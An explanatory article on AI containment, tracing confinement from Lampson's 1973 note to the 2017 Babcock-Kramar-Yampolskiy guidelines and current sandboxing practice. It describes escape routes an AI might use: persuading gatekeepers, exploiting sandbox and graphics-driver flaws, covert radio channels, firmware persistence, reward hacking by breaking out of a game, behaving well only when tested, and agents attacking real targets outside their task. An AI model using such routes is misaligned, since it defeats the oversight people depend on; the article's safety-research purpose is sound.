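# Containing advanced AI: the 2017 containment guidelines and the debate over whether a superintelligence can be isolated

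## What does it mean to contain an AI, and where did the idea come from?

AI containment, also called boxing or confinement, means running a possibly dangerous AI system so that it can affect or inform the outside world only through channels its operators have approved. The hardware, software and procedures that enforce this restriction make up the container. Most of the literature is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as able as a human at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, a system far more able than the best humans in almost every field. Neither existed when that literature was written.

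Suppose a company has trained a new model and does not yet know how it behaves. The company puts the model on a single computer in a locked room. The computer has no connection to any network, which engineers call an air gap, and the model runs inside a sandbox, a software environment that restricts what a program can access on its host. Two operators type a chemistry problem into a text terminal, which displays the model's answer and records it in a log. The terminal is the permitted channel. Any other exchange of information or influence with the outside that the operators did not authorise is an escape. A contained system that may only answer questions is called an oracle, and a person who communicates with it and has the power to release it is called a gatekeeper.

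The usual reason to contain an AI is to test it. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) expect careful developers to test an AGI thoroughly before using it, but warn that the test itself may be unsafe once the system reaches human level. Some goals would give the system a reason to tamper with the test environment, copy itself onto the internet or talk its developers into something dangerous. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) turned this analysis into engineering advice in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. The underlying problem is much older than either paper and first arose with ordinary programs.

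### Lampson's confinement problem

In the early 1970s, many users shared one large computer, and a user might run a program that belonged to somebody else. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) called the user the customer and the borrowed program the service. The customer has to give the service some private data to work on. If the service does its job badly, the customer has the wrong outputs as evidence, but if it passes the data to its owner, the customer will generally see no sign of it. Lampson defined confining a program as running it so that it cannot leak data to anyone but its caller, even if this may stop it from working.

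Lampson sorted possible leaks by the kind of channel that carries them. Storage channels include a file that the service writes and its owner later reads. Legitimate channels are meant to carry information out. Lampson's example is the service's bill, because the owner must get a copy and a service built to leak data can hide a few bits of the customer's data in the exact amount. Covert channels, such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is, were not designed to carry information at all. A covert channel may be slow and noisy, but with suitable coding a sender can get data through it reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

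The note develops its four rules in steps. *Total isolation* forbids a confined program to call any other program. This would be sufficient but is impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system (the "supervisor") count as calls and can leak information. *Transitivity* relaxes the rule by allowing a confined program to call others, provided that any program the customer does not trust is also confined. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it, and a trustworthy supervisor has to block every channel. To make this possible, *masking* requires that the caller, not the confined program, determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The bill, for example, can work like a purchase order, where the vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the amount, and the service can only accept or refuse. *Enforcement* requires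 the supervisor to make the program's effect on covert channels match what the caller specified, which may mean slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity. This can use a lot of computing resources, so a customer who will tolerate some leakage can instead settle for a cap on how much information the covert channels carry.

Lampson thought all this was feasible but recognized that there is probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

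Half a century later, the survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) still gives the four rules as the minimum requirements for confining an advanced AI. The rules fit together oddly, because the transitivity rule never applies to a program that is totally isolated and so makes no calls. Masking is the hardest to transfer to AI. It works for a bill, which the customer can calculate in advance, but operators who consult a system because it is better at chemistry than they are can't predict its answers, and would have no reason to run it if they could. So the legitimate channel, which Lampson could close by having the customer fix the bill beforehand, has to stay open when the confined program is an AI.

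### From borrowed programs to superintelligence

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, raised the question of confining AI at a 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA. Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, had argued that people could hold superhuman machines under rules or in physical confinement, examine their results and use them safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and compared the machine to a person locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

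The prisoner's only advantage here is speed. At a ratio of a million to one, ten years of the prisoner's thought take about five minutes of the masters' time. In those five minutes the prisoner can plan almost without limit, but the masters can read perhaps a page or two. Vinge's conclusion therefore depends on a handful of very well prepared messages being enough, and on the masters acting on what they read. His intuition is about the effect of advice and has little to do with physical confinement. This is easy to miss in the magazine version, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, where the helpful advice is gone and the prisoner simply finds a way to escape.

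The philosopher David Chalmers introduced the idea of a "leakproof" singularity in a talk in October 2009 and then in a 2010 paper. A singularity is a runaway growth of machine intelligence, and a leakproof one would take place inside a simulated world from which nothing gets out. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, summarizes the method as creating the AI in simulated worlds, providing no "red pills" (exits, after the film *The Matrix*), allowing no external input, and going slow.

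Chalmers did not believe that anyone could fully achieve this. A simulated world is useful only if somebody observes it, and observing it lets information out. The more serious difficulty was that a superintelligence in conversation with its observers could persuade them to release it. Even without conversation, if it had access to human texts, it could model human psychology and behave in whatever way would lead its observers to release it. This is the reason for his ban on information going in, a rule absent from Lampson's note. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, cites Chalmers's remark that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless" among the evidence for a consensus that confinement cannot last. Chalmers's own view was more mixed. He held that a superintelligence with a goal of getting out almost certainly would, but he also recommended virtual worlds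 for the early, weaker systems, because this was safer than giving them bodies and would probably allow at least a first period of observation.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, joined the two lines of thought. In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), he defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the confinement authority authorises it. An AI that breaks this restriction has escaped.

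The clause about authorisation answers the complaint that any observation is a leak, since observing the AI through an approved terminal is not an escape. It doesn't address the problem of an AI that persuades someone to release it. If a gatekeeper with the power to release the AI is persuaded to do so, the release was in one sense authorised. Whether the AI has "escaped" then depends on whether the authority is the person at the terminal or the organisation that wrote the rules. Yampolskiy's ambitions for the definition were modest. In the 2012 paper, he proposes a protocol that might delay the harm while people benefit from the system. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he calls secure long-term confinement unlikely and hopes to win researchers "a little more time".

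### Why expect the system to push against the walls?

Containing an AI is hardly worthwhile unless it would tend to escape. The standard reason to expect such a tendency comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain drives, by which he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", with no implication of emotion. For example, a system whose only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible would prove fewer if somebody switched it off or changed its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, because they would let it prove more theorems. The power switch and most of the world's computers are outside the container, so the container is an obstacle even to a system with a harmless-sounding goal.

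*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalized the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so developers cannot count on an intelligent system being kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources.

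Not everyone fully accepts the second thesis. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. The analysis finds a bias toward leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and leaving more choices open later. It finds no bias toward the other means on Bostrom's list, and Gallow concludes that the result lends at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. The weaker result is still a concern for containment, because being outside a locked room usually leaves more choices open than being inside it. Both the thesis and Gallow's result are about ideally rational agents, and how closely a given trained model resembles one is an empirical question.

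How strong a container must be also depends on how quickly the AI inside it improves. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good, quoted by Vinge, reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". A hard takeoff is a version of this in which a system goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in hours, days or weeks, while a soft takeoff takes years or decades. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that the jump would be sudden and local, and Hanson that growth would be gradual and spread over many developers.

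Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* reduces the matter to a formula, which *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* discusses:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improvement, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving further. If the system does the work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence, so constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and growth is steady. The same discussion covers the objection that the formula treats intelligence as a single quantity when it has many dimensions. A contained model might be far better than its operators at finding software flaws and still be a poor judge of people. Under a soft takeoff, operators can learn from small failures and rebuild the container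 before the next model arrives. A hard takeoff could leave a superintelligence in a container built for a much weaker system.

### Containment among the methods of control

Bostrom's book also supplied the terms most later writers use to classify containment and its alternatives. The EA Forum's *Capability control method* says that capability control restricts what an AI can do, while motivation selection tries to restrict what it wants to do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists four forms of capability control. Boxing minimises the system's interaction with the world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperation serves its goals. Stunting limits its faculties or information, though it is hard to limit them enough for safety without making the system useless. Tripwires are hidden checks that halt the system when it crosses a set limit.

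Containment in the narrow sense means boxing, but the other methods depend on it. A tripwire that halts a program accomplishes little if the program is already running somewhere else, and a reward works as an incentive only while the system cannot seize it. The name "capability control" is slightly misleading, because boxing changes a model's surroundings but leaves its capabilities the same. *Option control*, a later essay, addresses this by treating an agent's options as the product of its capabilities and its environment, with separate methods for controlling each.

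None of these methods gives a system good aims. The notes to *Superintelligence 13* suggest that boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly delay a superintelligence, and that a less careful developer's unconstrained system would eventually overtake it. They add that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled system might be nearly as useful as a friendly one, or could at least help its developers reach a safer position.

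### No action, no information, no harm

Writers who agree on the word "containment" often disagree, without noticing, about when it has succeeded. There are at least three standards in use.

In the simplest sense, containment means *no unauthorised action*. The system affects the outside world only through its approved channel. Drexler's physical confinement and air gaps both aim at this.

Lampson's standard is that no unauthorised information gets out. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) states this formally for AI: a contained machine must not leak classified information through its outputs or through the way it computes them. The paper remarks that if a machine were completely imprisoned in a virtual world, all information about the real world would be classified, so it could not help with any real problem.

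*No harm* is far more demanding. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues base their containment problem on whether running a given program on a given input will harm humans.

The locked room shows how much these differ. Suppose the model answers the chemistry problem with a recipe for a drug, the operators approve it, and the drug poisons and kills people. The model has leaked nothing and taken no unauthorised action. If someone in the next room learns from a stray signal what day the test began, information has escaped but no one is harmed. A model that damages the building's power supply has acted on the world without leaking information. So even if it is proven that no one can guarantee a program is harmless, an air gap might still keep that program off the internet. Even a perfect air gap would not make the program's answers safe to follow.

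*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that reducing a leak may not reduce the harm it does when both the sender and the receiver can act strategically. An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a record rather than a random fragment. Strategic agents with enough shared background knowledge can settle on the most important fact without communicating, so the channel only has to carry that fact's value. This may be a single bit, such as whether a person has a certain diagnosis. According to the paper, a cap on leakage limits harm only if the sender is not strategic, the parties lack the common ground to single out a harmful fact, or the cap is below the information content of the most harmful fact available. For a diagnosis that one person in a hundred has, that content averages about 0.08 bits per person. Lampson's bill would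 exceed that many times over, even with its form restricted until it could leak only "a few bits or tens of bits".

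## What did the 2017 guidelines propose?

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy wanted a container to protect the experiment inside it, as well as to protect the outside world by stopping the system from acting, leaking or doing harm. In 2016, the year before the guidelines, Babcock and colleagues described containment as preventing an AGI from tampering with its environment without authorisation and "maintaining the integrity of observations" during testing. If developers keep a system off the internet but read logs that it has altered, they learn nothing from the test.

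### Why testing needs a container

In the 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues agree with Vinge and other pessimists that containment is not a long-term solution. They propose using it temporarily, to build and test AGIs with more robust safety properties. Two such properties are value learning, where a system learns what people value and promotes it, and corrigibility, where a system helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. An AGI with both would not need a container. But experience with software suggests that developers are very unlikely to get these properties right on the first try, so they will have to run faulty versions to find out what is wrong with them.

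AI companies now use containment at about the same stage as the 2017 guidelines proposed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes measures for three stages: sandboxes for models still in research; alignment tests and close monitoring for models used inside the company; and protection against misuse and misalignment for models released to the public.

Running the faulty versions is the dangerous part because of what an AGI under test might try to do. In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues expect it to want control of its surroundings and copies of itself elsewhere. It would probably also want to pass the test, even if it lacked the property being tested. It would want systems like itself to go on existing, too, and would look for any security flaws that made these things possible. They expect this of a wide range of systems, though "certainly not all". Testing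 is the main way to study an AGI's intelligence and motives, so they conclude that the tests needed to find out whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

The conclusion follows if developers have no safer way to learn the same things. It is weaker under a soft takeoff, where developers can learn from less capable versions first. But in the 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues also warn that the first system with human-level general intelligence may emerge unexpectedly from a project with narrower aims, and that its developers might then run it without the precautions they would otherwise have taken. Because developers have to choose a container before they know what will go into it, Babcock and colleagues want it to hold even an AGI significantly more intelligent than anyone anticipated.

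### The Super Mario example

The 2016 paper illustrates the danger with an AGI, perhaps as capable as one of the smartest humans, whose developers train it to play *Super Mario Brothers* with the sole objective of getting a high score. It starts with running and jumping, then explores everything else the game allows, including effects that its developers would call bugs but that are as much a part of the AGI's world as electricity is of ours.

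Human players have used such bugs to skip levels and even to run their own code inside the game. A player who can run code can set the score to the largest number that fits in the game's score field, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion. The AGI might stop there. But the software that passes it the score may use a larger field, in which case the AGI could get a much higher score by breaking out of the game and into the computer that runs it. By then it would have escaped two restricted environments, raising its score by many orders of magnitude each time. It would be running on a server, where it might discover the internet and the existence of humanity.

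The AGI in this story escapes because escaping raises the number, not because it dislikes its developers or wants to be free. This makes the example more persuasive than a story about a hostile machine, but the example assumes that training produces a system that pursues the number itself, rather than one with habits that used to raise it.

The scenario's ending is weaker than its earlier steps. Babcock and colleagues imagine the AGI learning of "other games of Mario suffering from low scores" and setting out to rescue them. A system whose goal is a high score in its own game has no reason to raise scores in others. It might stop, or it might use the server to protect its score from interference, which would still be worrying. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that the result could be harmless. The earlier steps matter most for containment, and they don't depend on the ending.

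### Six requirements for a container

The 2016 paper starts from an ideal in which an AGI's operation is a series of pure, deterministic function calls. The same input always gives the same output, and nothing else in the computer changes. Real machines depart from this ideal in many ways, and each requirement is there to prevent some of them:

- The container should block unintended input and output channels. This rules out internet access, and also less obvious routes such as radio interference or data left behind by an earlier test.
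- It should protect logs and debugging information. A programmer who inspects the AGI's state should see the computation that took place, and not something the AGI has decided to show.
- It should support reliable tripwires. The AGI should not be able to remove them or study them in detail.
- It should make runs reproducible, so that developers can repeat strange behaviour with extra instruments attached. Any randomness should come from a known starting value.
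- It should allow a secure reset, which returns the hardware to a pristine state after each test.
- It should isolate tests from one another, so that experiments on the same hardware cannot exchange information.

Slides by Babcock, also titled *The AGI Containment Problem*, add a seventh, which is that the container runs only the code the developers want, where they want it.

An air gap helps with the first requirement but does little for the rest. Reproducibility and accurate logs are mainly there to help developers trust their results, rather than to prevent escape. In 2016 no available software met all six requirements, but Babcock and colleagues believed that developers could build a secure container from existing techniques and a few new components.

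A container that met all six requirements would still not resolve one of the paper's concerns. An AGI that knows it is being tested has an incentive to pass. If it behaves well for that reason, the log will be accurate, but the developers may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers have observed current systems behaving differently depending on whether they infer that they are in a simulation or in the real world. The requirements only stop a system from falsifying the record of a test. To tell whether it is behaving well just to pass, developers would also have to understand the internal state that an accurate debugger shows them.

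Today's sandboxes also differ from the 2016 container in what they enclose. Babcock and colleagues wanted to put the AGI's own computation inside. In the testing tools that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in 2025, the model runs elsewhere, and only the actions it requests take place in the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents this separation as a security advantage, because the testing software issues every command from outside. However, the sandbox places no limits on the machine that runs the model, so a developer who wanted to meet all six requirements would have to secure that machine separately.

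### Seven subproblems

The guidelines broaden the 2016 analysis into seven subproblems: threat modelling, the trade-off between security and usability, concrete mechanisms, management of sensitive information, human factors, tripwires, and graceful degradation. Concrete mechanisms are the software and hardware barriers. Sensitive information is whatever would help the AGI plan an escape or manipulate people, and human factors cover the people it might manipulate. Graceful degradation means the system stays secure when one part fails.

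Babcock and colleagues covered all seven parts rather than studying one closely, because they wanted to avoid blind spots. Some parts turned out to affect each other in surprising ways. For example, research on human factors suggested that a tripwire might have to censor its own report of what set it off. Babcock and colleagues don't explain why, but presumably a detailed report would give the AGI another way to get a message to its operators.

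The guidelines also set three standards for judging a container. It should be sound, meaning that people can eventually become confident in it after enough independent review. It should have breadth, because nobody knows what kind of team or algorithm will produce the first AGI. And it should be usable with the tools that researchers already have. The concern is that a container might work well until a frustrated researcher disables something essential to get round a limitation, so a stricter design can be less secure in practice.

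The need for review is also the guidelines' main argument for starting early. They quote a saying among security engineers that anyone can invent a security system that they themselves cannot break. Finding out whether other people can break it takes years, and an escaped AGI might not leave time for a second attempt.

### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and can do. For what an AGI would want, the guidelines assume Omohundro's drives. Babcock and colleagues argue that even if an AGI turns out not to have these drives, the assumption may still serve as "a sort of upper bound on the difficulty of the problem", since little could be more dangerous than a superintelligence bent on world domination.

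This is reasonable for deliberate escapes, because a container that holds a system trying hard to get out should also hold an equally able system that doesn't care. But it sets a worst case only for motive, so developers still have to estimate ability. It also leaves out harm that involves no escape. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test that gave agents internet access, which they used in a few runs against real targets outside their task. Making the container harder to escape would not have helped, because the operators had granted that access themselves.

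The guidelines classify an AGI's abilities using Bostrom's list of six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification (getting better at thinking, for instance by improving one's own programming), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. They use this list rather than a single scale of intelligence, citing the example of Deep Blue, which was superhuman at chess but worse than people at everything else. An AGI strong in strategizing and hacking might plan an escape through security flaws. If it was also strong in technology research, it might find covert channels that nobody had thought of. An AGI strong in social manipulation could persuade or trick people into helping it, and its other superpowers could help by letting it make attractive offers or serious threats.

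Developers can use the list to decide what to guard. If a model finds software flaws easily but judges people poorly, they should worry about the software around it, but can probably let their staff talk to it. If it judges people well but struggles to find software flaws, an ordinary sandbox might be enough, and the danger would come from its conversations with staff.

Intelligence amplification fits awkwardly into the scheme. Babcock and colleagues group it with the abilities that help an AGI make offers or threats, but a system that can improve itself may gain any of the other abilities during the test, which would make the developers' estimate out of date. They recognise this elsewhere, calling the power to self-modify particularly important to monitor and control. They don't provide a way to measure any of the six abilities, but they list as future work finding upper and lower bounds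 on how well an AGI could discover particular kinds of security flaw.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

The best-known part of both papers is a three-grade scale. The 2016 paper defines each grade by the burden it places on developers. The 2017 guidelines still describe this burden but also discuss how much confidence to place in each grade.

| Grade | Cost to developers (2016) | Confidence (2017) | Examples |
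|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, like developing and using a software library | Unlikely to hold a superintelligence, but useful against weaker systems | An off-switch within reach, firewalls, software sandboxes, virtual machines |
| Medium | Noticeable loss of performance or ease of development | Between the other two, with no stated standard | Stopping the AI from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs, live outside supervision with practice drills, specialised hardware |
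| Heavy | Severe loss of performance, ease of development or usefulness | Strong theoretical reason to think that nothing can get round it | A few yes-or-no questions with securely shuffled answers, running the AGI under encryption, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

Running an AGI under encryption means transforming its computation so that the intermediate steps are meaningless to anyone without a key, which the developers keep elsewhere.

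A more expensive or inconvenient containment measure does not always justify more confidence in its security. A data centre in a very inaccessible place is expensive, but distance gives no theoretical guarantee of containment, so the measure is heavy under the 2016 definition but only doubtfully so under the 2017 one. The guidelines also consider a reliable mechanism that slows nothing down but does not work with researchers' favourite tools. They would class it as medium until somebody fixes the compatibility problem. The fix would not change the mechanism's security, so the grade in this case measures only inconvenience.

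The medium level is the least clearly defined. Medium measures are supposed to add "modest costs" and keep the total within the same order of magnitude, which could still make a project several times more expensive. Babcock's slides describe the costs as "large but reasonable". The guidelines also list instruction-level virtualisation, in which software imitates a processor one instruction at a time, as a medium measure, but a later page attributes heavy computational overhead to what seems to be the same technique.

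Earlier work had mostly assumed a superintelligence, so it concentrated on heavy containment. Babcock and colleagues thought this sensible but incomplete, because they did not expect developers to use such heavy measures. They argued that researchers who think their project will fall short of human-level AGI will accept only simple, convenient measures, while those who know they may have a human-level system will probably accept modest burdens. But in a race between developers, of the kind Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled, heavy measures "would cause anyone applying them to fall behind".

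If this is right, competing developers will refuse the measures that might contain a superintelligence and accept only those that probably won't. The guidelines are most useful for less capable systems, and for groups that don't have an AGI yet and want to be sure that it doesn't escape before they notice what they have made. The guidelines are written for a laboratory where disconnection is at least possible, but in the slides Babcock expects all AGI experiments to take place on computers with a network connection "so developers can get work done".

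Developers have since accepted more inconvenience than the slides suggest. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, reports a move to offline environments for training and evaluating its internal frontier models. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened its controls. Both cases are still consistent with the prediction. An offline model that can write and run code is far more useful than one that answers a few yes-or-no questions, so these look like the medium measures that, according to the guidelines, responsible researchers would adopt.

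### What is missing

The 2017 paper contains few instructions that a developer could follow. Babcock and colleagues say that a prototype container can combine several existing tools, and that its makers should test it with common machine-learning software and publish the code. They did not build a container, report no experiment with a contained system, and give no probability that any grade of containment will fail. Their claim that cybersecurity tools will "substantially mitigate" the risk of escapes is a judgement based on experience with ordinary software.

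The most serious gap in the guidelines is that they give no rule for choosing a grade of containment. A developer deciding between light and medium containment would want to compare the extra cost with the reduction in risk, which is the drop in the chance of escape multiplied by the damage an escape would do. The guidelines give a rough idea of the cost but no figures for the chance of escape or the damage. They leave it to future work to analyse the risk at each grade and indicate which one is likely to be necessary. The nearest thing to a rule is a remark from 2016 that research at the time needed only light containment, but that this would probably not be enough for an AGI that had demonstrated self-improvement. The remark covers only the two extremes and omits most of the cases a developer would find hard.

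A rule would also run into the original problem with testing, because developers need to know what the system can do before they choose a grade, but they have to run it in a container of some grade to find out. A cautious team could start with a heavier container than it expects to need and relax it as results come in. The guidelines don't describe such a procedure, and it would put the heaviest burden on the team at the start, when the system may well be harmless.

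Organisations that test models today have had to devise their own rules. METR, which evaluates frontier models, offers two levels of isolation in its testing software. Its *Isolation Levels* advises using "strict" for any task that can run that way and "standard" for the rest. This rule is easy to follow, but it depends on what the task allows, not on how dangerous the model is. Even the strict level has exceptions. A task that needs a graphics processor, the kind of chip that machine learning relies on, can run at that level only if the user lets that part run in an ordinary container without the extra barrier. The guidelines had warned that these processors would be a problem for containment.

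AISI replaced the single scale with three, which separately grade the tools a model may use, how well the sandbox protects the host computer, and what the model may reach over a network. Senior staff and technical leads set the level for each test according to its risks. This seems better than one scale from light to heavy, because a test may need both a strong barrier around the host computer and a wide choice of tools. It still relies on somebody's judgement of the risk, and the *Singapore Consensus* continues to list secure containment as a growing research challenge.

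### The 2018 critical review

A small group at Capitol Technology University in Maryland soon used the guidelines in its own work. Pittman and Soboleski (2018) thought the field lacked an agreed vocabulary, so they drew one up from the existing literature in *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment*, with 32 coded concepts and the relations between them. They did not try to validate it. Some of the paper's assumptions are hard to reconcile with the guidelines. It states that containment can exist only in the digital world, which leaves no obvious place for a locked room or a remote data centre. It also cites the guidelines as evidence that containment researchers prefer to delay or ban AI, although the guidelines' stated purpose is to let researchers build and test it.

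In their critical review *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby treat an AGI as potentially malicious software and look for lessons in existing attacks. They discuss voice commands that people cannot understand but voice assistants obey, images made to fool image classifiers, and a program that uses machine learning to help find and exploit weaknesses in websites. None of these examples involves a contained system trying to get out. The first two show that people can deceive an AI, which would matter if the container used one as a guard, and the third shows an AI helping with an attack.

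Pittman and colleagues suggest that a narrow AI might guard an AGI, and they cite the generative adversarial network as an existing example. This is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One produces fake images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. But as Pittman and colleagues themselves describe, training ideally ends with the second network giving every image a probability of 0.5, because it can no longer tell real from fake. A guard in that condition would do no better than chance, although the same result counts as success for an image generator.

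The comparison with malicious software is sound in principle, and Babcock and colleagues had already made it in their 2016 paper. They called malware containment the most similar well-studied problem, but thought that its requirements differed significantly and that its tools left many parts of the AGI problem unsolved. The review does not discuss those differences.

In their review, Pittman and colleagues mainly criticise "stovepiping", which means developing protective mechanisms separately without integrating them. They argue that this concentrates risk, prevents information sharing and leaves isolated vulnerabilities through which an AGI might leak, and they cite both papers by Babcock and colleagues when raising the problem. But the guidelines call for several different mechanisms in overlapping layers, with detectors that alert the developers when one layer fails, and the review never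 discusses this design. If Pittman and colleagues mean that Babcock and colleagues overlooked the need to combine defences, they are mistaken.

It is also unclear whether more integration would be safer. The guidelines recommend dissimilar mechanisms so that a flaw in one does not compromise the others. If a single program controlled every mechanism, as the review's call for unified controls might suggest, an AGI that took over that program would defeat them all.

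A narrower version of the criticism does apply. The guidelines say that the seven subproblems affect one another, but they give little detail about how the parts should communicate, such as who receives an alarm, what it may contain, and whether it halts the system automatically or waits for an operator to decide. Such gaps show up when engineers build a system, which Babcock and colleagues had not done.

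## Can a computer be sealed against the program running inside it?

In the 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues reviewed tools for building a container but did not build one themselves. Plenty of sandboxing software already existed, so they thought it premature to write more from scratch and advised researchers to adapt what was there, although none of its makers had AGI in mind. They sorted the tools into five kinds, each of which blocks a program at a different point and depends on different things working properly.

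### Five kinds of isolation

Suppose an AI program tries to send a message over the internet.

*Language-based restriction* can stop a program before it even tries to open a connection, because the developers write it in a language that gives it no way to do so. The language also has to be memory-safe, so that the program cannot overwrite parts of the computer's memory that don't belong to it. Otherwise the program might plant new instructions there and run them. The developers have to trust the language's software and every library the program calls. Machine-learning libraries are a weak point because they often do their heavy arithmetic in C or C++, which are not memory-safe. In the 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues imagine an AGI exploiting an error in its own code by "thinking about" a number that the code cannot handle. Even safe code leaves some risk, because some computations can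 cause faults in the memory hardware.

With *operating-system sandboxing*, the program can request a connection, but the operating system blocks it. Before any risky code runs, the sandbox switches off most of the system's services and specifies which files and other resources the program may use. The developers have to trust the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program on the machine shares.

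A *virtual machine* gives the program its own operating system, running inside the real one. The program could take over the inner system and send its message, but it would be sending it through an imitation network card, and the software outside can discard whatever arrives there. For the isolation to hold, both that software and the processor features that keep the two systems apart must work correctly.

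*Instruction-level emulation* puts software between the program and the processor, so that the program's instructions never run directly on the real chip. Analysts study malicious software this way. Emulation is slow, and the emulator is itself a complicated program in which a single mistake might let the contained program escape.

With *physical isolation*, or an air gap, the computer has no network cable that could carry a message. This requires no software to block the network, but it relies on people not plugging anything in.

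When the guidelines call for dissimilar layers, they mean tools from as many of these five kinds as possible.

Part of this picture is out of date, because operators now let coding agents write and run their own code. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues found it hard to see how an AGI could do this without exploiting a memory error or using a feature that let it modify itself. Today's coding agents don't need to defeat the language-based restriction, so an escape attempt would begin at the operating-system sandbox.

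### Graphics processors and clusters

Graphics processors, which work alongside a computer's main processor, are difficult to isolate. The operating system controls them through software called a driver, which is complicated and needs low-level access to the hardware. A program that exploited a flaw in the driver could gain that access directly. The guidelines suggest checking and limiting the commands a program can send to the graphics processor, or modifying open-source drivers, but Babcock and colleagues were not yet sure how best to handle the risk. METR makes an exception for graphics processors even at its strict level of isolation, which suggests that the difficulty remains nearly a decade after the paper.

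Advanced AI also needs many computers at once. Babcock and colleagues expected these to form a cluster inside one data centre, connected to each other but not to the internet. Each machine would run an untrusted AI process with few privileges and a trusted enforcer with many. They expected most existing sandboxing tools to be unsuitable for a cluster, or to need considerable adaptation, since most treat the network as the outside world. In a cluster, the AI's own computation passes over the network, so the developers have to allow traffic that a process could also use to attack another machine. If all the machines run the same software, a flaw that can be exploited on one can probably be exploited on the rest.

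### The vulnerability survey and the limits of an air gap

Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of known software flaws. Critical vulnerabilities had been discovered within the previous two years in every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they checked, and the rate of new discoveries suggested there were many more. They thought people could probably find and fix all the flaws that are easy for a human to find. But they saw no reason to think that any of these products could withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence, or ever would.

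The survey is informal, and the guidelines don't include the number of products it covered or the number of flaws found in each. A product's record of flaws also depends partly on how many people have looked for them, so an obscure product with a clean record could easily be less secure than a popular one with a bad record. This weakens the guidelines' advice to treat a project's security history as a warning about its future. But the main conclusion only requires that serious flaws keep turning up in products that many experts have examined, which is hard to dispute.

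With an air gap, developers don't have to rely on these products to block the network, but according to the guidelines, it leaves the tests, the monitoring systems and the hardware unprotected. A program might alter firmware, the software built into a device, and the change could survive after the developers wipe the disk for the next test. A disconnected AGI could therefore affect the next AGI tested on the machine, or whoever connects the machine to a network later.

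In 2016, Babcock and colleagues warned that developers might create unintended connections across the air gap to get round technical problems. An AGI could also adjust its computation so that the hardware gives off radio signals, which is a covert channel in Lampson's sense. Shielding against this exists, but its use is mainly military. The radio route seems less urgent than the others because, unlike a forgotten cable, it needs a receiver and somebody outside who can interpret the signal.

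Even so, an air gap has one advantage over any sandbox, because an attacker who has broken every program on the machine still has no network connection.

### Layers, and what defeats all of them

Babcock and colleagues wanted overlapping layers of containment, which security engineers call defence in depth. A program can reach an outer layer only after breaking through the ones inside it. Detectors would sit in the outer layers, where they would be hard to find or disable for a program that had broken only an inner one. If an escape attempt failed, the developers could then shut the AGI down before it used its progress to get any further.

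The arithmetic looks very good at first. Suppose a container has three layers, each of which fails in 1 test out of 20. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same test is

1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/8,000

Now suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance that the AI has some single ability that defeats all three layers. It might be very good at finding unknown flaws in complicated software, for instance, and all three layers might consist of complicated software. The total chance of escape becomes

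1/100 + (99/100 × 1/8,000) ≈ 0.0101, or about 1 in 99

The shared weakness accounts for nearly all of the total. A fourth layer of the same quality would cut the independent part to 1 in 160,000, but it would cut the total only from about 1 in 99 to about 1 in 100. Halving the chance of the shared weakness would cut the total to about 1 in 195.

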